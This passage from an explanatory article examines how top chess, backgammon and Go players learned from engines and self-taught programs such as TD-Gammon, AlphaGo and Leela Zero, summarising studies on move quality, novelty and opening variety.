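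Bilalić and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that engines had been far ahead of people since the mid-2000s and top players already used them to prepare. The researchers put the new engines' gain in strength at less than 30 Elo points. That seems low, since NNUE gave Stockfish about 90 points in its own tests, but either number is small beside the roughly 700 points that separate Stockfish 16 from Carlsen. The older engines were already good enough for a grandmaster to check whether a move was a mistake. Players also had little room to improve, as some at the top had reached 97% accuracy over a whole year. In Go, engines were much weaker than the best players until self-taught programs arrived, and professionals improved quickly afterwards.

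Improvement is also hard to measure when rivals prepare with the same engines, because each then faces harder problems over the board than before. A player may understand more and still make as many mistakes, because the opponent has chosen positions where mistakes are easy to make. A general improvement would not show up in results either, since every point one player gains, another loses.

The data also cover only three years after the second batch of AlphaZero games, 2019 to 2021, and accuracy fell in the last two for both the top players and the juniors. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster time controls or playing from home during the pandemic may have been responsible. They also point out that the fall coincided with Leela's arrival, but they say in their introduction that Leela had been public since 2018. Anicker thinks the most likely cause is that players had started to deviate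 on purpose from the lines engines rate highest, to confuse their opponents. If so, low accuracy could be a sign that engines influenced players, although Anicker doesn't test this.

### Preparing to surprise people

Players depart from the moves engines recommend because everybody has the same engines. According to TechSpot, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both sides know to be equal. All 12 classical games of Carlsen's 2018 title match against Caruana were draws, and many feared that perfect preparation would end classical chess.

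By the 2024 Candidates tournament, some players had found a way around this. Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa met the Ruy Lopez with a move that engines had long rated as inferior. Peter Leko, a former world title challenger who was commentating, said he had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself early on and lost. Nakamura also chose a little-studied branch of a well-known opening, but only drew. Doggers told Bloomberg that players had given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and were now "going for surprises."

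An equal engine score is based on perfect play, which may be much harder for one player than the other. Suppose that after a rare move, White has to find five good replies in a row to keep the balance, and has an 80% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the "equal" position is a good practical choice for Black if Black has prepared the line. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) estimates how hard an engine's best line is for people to follow. It finds that in every type of opening examined, the line is often hard for beginners and intermediate players over a wide range of engine scores.

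Computer preparation can hurt the player who uses it. A commentator on the 2024 world championship match, whom Anicker quotes, described a "disconnection" between players' computer preparation and their own understanding. A player can memorise a line that an engine approves and then not know how to continue when the opponent leaves it. The grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls accepting an engine's suggestions uncritically "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top move.

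Anicker draws on 271 hours of commentary from world championship matches and Candidates tournaments between 2013 and 2024 to argue that engines have become the only authority on which moves are good. Commentators who want to praise a move that the engine does not rate highly may call it good "practically speaking", but that phrase appears only 24 times in the corpus, which is weak evidence of a general habit. The commentary does illustrate an influence that has little to do with strategic ideas. A grandmaster who uses Stockfish to check that a forgotten line is playable has adopted the engine's judgement, but the plan itself may be a hundred years old.

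Other players want to make memorised openings impossible. Carlsen declined to defend his title after the 2021 match and has since promoted freestyle chess, also called Chess960, which Bobby Fischer invented to escape opening theory. The pieces start in a random arrangement, which makes long memorised lines nearly useless. Tomašev and colleagues had attributed interest in new variants to fewer decisive games and growing reliance on home preparation. Chess.com and other organisers also like randomised starts because they lead to more mistakes, which entertain viewers.

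Freestyle chess, in which the pieces start on different squares, could also help measure adoption. Memorised moves do not apply there, but general ideas, such as using the h-pawn to cramp a king, still do. If players use the engines' plans as often in freestyle as in ordinary chess, they have probably learned the ideas and not just the moves.

### Whether engines narrow or widen variety

Many chess players worry that engines make everyone play alike. *Mixture of Masters*, a 2026 paper on language models that imitate individual grandmasters, includes a survey of chess experts. Of those who answered, 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style, and all agreed that surprise and variability still matter in games between people. These are opinions, but the two are compatible. Players who consult the same engine may judge positions more alike and still look for different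 lines because their opponents have consulted it too.

The counts show little sign that opening choices have narrowed. According to Olson's figures, the shares of White's main first moves have changed little since the 1970s, and choices on move six of the Najdorf have become more varied. Neither count covers moves 10 to 20, where memorised lines are most common and any convergence would probably be strongest.

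Grandmasters' middlegames also still differ from those of engines. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) compares grandmasters' games with those of top engines, using "tension" for the pressure that builds as pieces attack and defend one another. Middlegame tension peaks lower in human games, even at classical time controls. People also capture more often, on 20.2% of moves compared with 13.0% for engines. Part of this gap may come from game length, because a game has at most 30 captures and a longer game spreads them over more moves. But the lower peak suggests that grandmasters still simplify positions that engines keep complicated, perhaps because people have limited time to calculate them.

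Some convergence may not be due to engines. Lappo and colleagues (2023) name online broadcasts of tournaments, along with engines, as a possible cause of recent changes in how masters choose openings. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that the variety of openings in Go records peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before any program could beat a professional, so openings can converge without strong engines.

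## What players of Go and backgammon learned from self-taught programs

Players' adoption of ideas from self-taught programs is easier to trace in backgammon and Go than in chess. Experts in both games changed how they played within a few years of a program choosing different moves from theirs, and researchers have measured the change in Go move by move.

### A backgammon opening that experts gave up

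In backgammon, two players each race 15 pieces, called checkers, around a board of 24 points, moving them according to the roll of two dice. If a checker is alone on a point, an opposing checker that lands there sends it back to the start.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated each side's chances of winning and of winning a "gammon", which counts double. For each roll, the first versions tried every legal play and chose the one that led to the best estimate. Later versions also considered the opponent's replies.

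TD-Gammon learned by comparing each estimate of the chance of winning with the next one. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning before a turn and 60% after it. The later estimate is based on more information, so training adjusts the weights to move the earlier estimate slightly towards 60%. On the last turn, the program uses the actual result instead of a later estimate. What the network learns about the ends of games therefore spreads back to earlier positions. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning, hence the "TD". AlphaZero compares its estimate for every position with the final result and also learns from its search.

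The first version received only the positions of the checkers as input. After 200,000 games against itself, it played like an intermediate human, about as well as an earlier program of Tesauro's trained on an expert's judgements. Tesauro then added inputs for features that experts use, such as the strength of a blockade. After 1.5 million games, the 1993 version lost to the expert Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. The strongest versions, like the chess program Meep, were self-taught in a limited sense, because people chose some of the features and self-play determined how much each one counted.

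Experts used to play opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", which means using the 1 to move a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point. If the opponent doesn't hit that checker, a second one can join it on the next turn to form a strong block, but 15 of the 36 possible rolls hit it. TD-Gammon rated "splitting" higher, a safer play that uses the 1 to move one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point. Tournament players tried splitting and did well, and within a few years slotting had disappeared from tournaments.

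The change came after the program's evaluation and affected exactly the rolls where that evaluation differed from the experts' view, so it passes the first two tests of adoption. The evidence that players did better is weaker, because it comes from their experience rather than a count of results. Splitting was a revalued idea, since there are only a few ways to play a 1 from the starting position and experts knew them all. The program's evaluation did not settle the question, as slotting with a 2-1 reappeared in 2006.

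### AlphaGo, move 37 and AlphaGo Zero

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved through self-play.

AlphaGo's most famous move is the 37th of the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players would normally go at that stage. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022). Schut and colleagues give the move as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. It is a poor example of what a program can find without people, though, because AlphaGo began by learning from human games. It learned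 from them to predict what a person would play, and its search then selected a different move.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. The difference matters for the studies below, as does the question of which programs players could run themselves:

| Program | How it learned | Result | Could players use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | No, they saw only its games |
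| Leela, update of February 2017 | A method like AlphaGo's | Stronger than the best players | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Self-play only | Beat the 2016 version 100–0 after three days of training | No |
| Leela Zero, October 2017 | Self-play only, like AlphaGo Zero | South Korea's national team trained with it | Yes |

(Leela Chess Zero is the later chess counterpart of Leela Zero.)

No human Go player has been rated above 3,900. A player with that rating would be expected to beat AlphaGo Zero, rated 5,185, in about one game in 1,600. AlphaGo Zero's rating comes entirely from games between programs, because people would lose too consistently for their games to measure its strength.

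Mok Jin-seok, who directed South Korea's national Go team, said after seeing a few of AlphaGo Zero's games that the self-taught program seemed to play more like a human than earlier versions of AlphaGo. He also said players had already been imitating those versions.

### Professional moves before and after 2017

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how far professional Go players' moves fell short of those preferred by the program Leela Zero. They analyzed the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. For each move, Leela Zero estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after its own preferred move. If these were 47% and 50%, the gap was 3 percentage points. Professionals cannot consult programs during a game, so a smaller gap means they had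 learned something beforehand.

Before the Leela update of February 2017, the average gap was 2.47 points. Afterwards it was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. Players had been improving by less than 0.01 points per quarter, and after the update they improved by about 0.12. By the end of 2019, the gain had reached 1.3 points.

Professionals also played Leela Zero's first choice more often, and made a third fewer errors that lost at least 10 points. Players under 27 improved by 0.2 to 0.27 points more than older ones, although the two groups had followed the same trend before the update. The younger players' share of wins against older opponents rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. After allowing for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated that the younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points.

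That gain in wins matters because Leela Zero is a biased measure of play. It resembles the programs that players had been studying, so a smaller gap could partly reflect a preference for the same moves. Programs of this kind can also be wrong, as the attacks on KataGo showed. But preferring different moves would not by itself have helped younger players win.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without access to the programs. Older players used them too, so comparing the age groups probably understates the effect. Two other comparisons support their explanation. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. The release of Crazy Stone in 2015 brought no improvement. That program was rated just under 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best players.

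### Korean players in the army

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) uses a better comparison group, South Korean professionals who could not use the programs when they appeared because they were in the army. Men in South Korea must serve for 18 to 24 months.

A study compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, from games played between January 2014 and March 2020, with the moves Leela Zero would have chosen. The gap between the two hardly narrowed in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release in October 2017. For most of that time, players could study AlphaGo's games but had no strong program of their own. The gap narrowed markedly after Leela Zero came out, mostly in each player's first 50 moves.

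*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier version of the study, compares players who had access to the programs with players who were in the army and had no access for at least six months. The players with access improved significantly more, but only after open-source programs became available. Army service could itself have made players worse, so the researchers also looked at players who had served before the programs existed. Those players' moves were as good as before they joined.

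This is the strongest evidence in any of the three games that a program caused players to improve, because players' access did not depend on how keen they were to learn, as it could have in the comparisons by age and country. However, the control group can only have been a small part of the 357 players in the data, so the test could have missed a small improvement in that group.

The timing also suggests that seeing a strong program's moves was not enough. Leela Zero showed players several candidate moves, with a winning chance and predicted continuation for each. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning rather than its actions, although the program gives no reasons for its moves.

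In an essay on the research, Karlsson suggests that players absorbed a great number of the program's moves and relied less on rules of thumb. A strong amateur replied in the comments that players benefit from asking the program questions. A player who thinks a suggested move has a refutation can play the refutation, see how the program responds, and find out which stone makes the difference. The two explanations are compatible, and the study tests neither.

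### Whether players copied or understood

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), looked at new moves. It used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17.

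To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before, and subtracted its number from 60. A game that left known paths at move 10 scored 50, and one that left at move 15 scored 45. These scores also jumped after 2016–17. The table gives the quality of new and familiar moves in percentage points of winning chance, compared with familiar moves in the earlier period:

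| | Before the new programs | After them | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

New moves improved nearly twice as much as familiar ones but remained slightly worse on average. Because the measure counts any departure from earlier games, including bad ones, these are new moves rather than new concepts in the terms used for chess.

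Players could have produced both increases by memorising what programs play. The 2023 study tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice. The researchers removed these, and the remaining moves still improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the database, so players could hardly have memorised the right answer. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well.
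- Players also improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the new programs arrived. This should have made copied moves look familiar, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

In the first result, 40% is the share of all moves that matched KataGo's. It does not show how much of the improvement came from copying and how much from understanding, so Karlsson's essay misreads it as meaning that 40% of the improvement could have come from memorised moves.

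The tests rule out memorising whole games more convincingly than memorising parts of them. Go players learn standard corner sequences, which they can repeat from memory even when the position as a whole is new. Players also studied with Leela Zero and other programs, whose top moves sometimes differ from KataGo's, so removing KataGo's choices does not remove every copied move. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation, and the evidence supports that.

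Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player in 2020, said he studies by trying to understand the winning chance a program gives each move. He also uses the program to predict what opponents will play early in a game, which is closer to the memorised preparation of chess players. He considered the old habit of replaying games with colleagues to find mistakes "almost meaningless" now that a program could identify them.

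What people copy without understanding may not last. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with a planning puzzle in which people chose eight steps through a network to collect as many points as possible. Each person first watched the previous person's solution, in chains of eight. In half of the 1,600 chains, an algorithm took the second place. Its solutions could include an early loss for a later gain, which people tend to avoid. The next person in the chain scored higher, but the improvement soon disappeared because people copied solutions with an early loss less faithfully. Go professionals have an advantage over these participants because they can return to the program every day, while the participants had 15 seconds to enter a solution and saw the algorithm's answer at most once.

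### Whether variety shrank

The rise in new moves did not transform Go openings. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and grouped them by Black's first move and White's reply, which largely determine the type of game that follows. Players have used 256 such pairs, but eight account for 90% of the games.

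Beheim measured the variety of openings with entropy, as McGrath and colleagues did for chess. Variety was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when the new programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly change then fell back to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared. Within one major family, in which the players begin on matching points in neighbouring corners, there were fewer common continuations after 2016.

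So the programs did not start the long decline in variety. Beheim links the decline to players now forming a few large groups instead of many small ones, which leads them to settle on the same openings more quickly. The study of new moves does not contradict this, because a game can begin with two ordinary moves and still depart from known play at move nine.

Beheim also sees the self-taught programs as a natural experiment on human opening theory. The programs mostly arrived at openings that people already played, as AlphaZero had in chess, although some people had predicted in 2016 that centuries of openings would turn out to be mistaken.

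Professionals may have changed more in the middle of the game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "tension", or how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. In professional games it was stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high. Professionals since 2016 leave more of the board unsettled than earlier players did, which brings their play closer to that of the programs. They have gained some skill at handling these positions, but human error rates still climb as unresolved fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates stay low.

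Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise in tension to learning from programs. They note that stronger players normally have lower tension, so ordinary improvement would have reduced it. But the rise began eight years before AlphaGo. They link its start to early programs such as Crazy Stone, which were far weaker than professionals and, according to Choi and colleagues, did not improve professionals' moves. Something else probably caused the first part of the rise.

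### Why the effect is clearer in Go than in chess

Go professionals had no program worth learning from before AlphaGo. The February 2017 update of the Go program Leela gave Go players their first good one. Chess players had already prepared with superhuman engines for more than a decade before AlphaZero, and AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero gave them better programs to learn from.

Earlier chess history supports this explanation. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Gaessler and Piezunka of 20,000 chess players between 1970 and 2000, when chess computers were spreading. The computers improved the results of players weaker than the machines, but not of stronger players. If that pattern holds, the best players should have gained most from conventional engines once these overtook them, long before 2017. That would explain why Bilalić and colleagues did not find a significant effect of neural-network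 engines on today's elite players.

Changes in how people play are also easier to measure in Go than in chess. The strong Go programs were free and arrived within a few months, whereas chess computers spread over decades. Go games almost never end in a draw, because White gets a fixed number of points for moving second, usually including a half point. A slightly better opening can therefore turn a loss into a win, while in elite chess the game is often drawn either way.

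The comparison with chess has limits. The Go studies show that experts can learn from a program that doesn't explain itself, provided that it is much stronger than they are and they can query it. They provide little evidence on whether learning by self-play alone makes a program a better teacher. Choi and colleagues used as their starting point an update to a program that followed AlphaGo's method, and Leela Zero, which learned without human games, appeared only eight months later. Go players therefore got superhuman programs and programs that learned without human games at almost the same time, and the data cannot be used to separate the two effects.

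In chess, they arrived more than ten years apart, so chess is better for studying what self-play adds, even though the effect there is much smaller.
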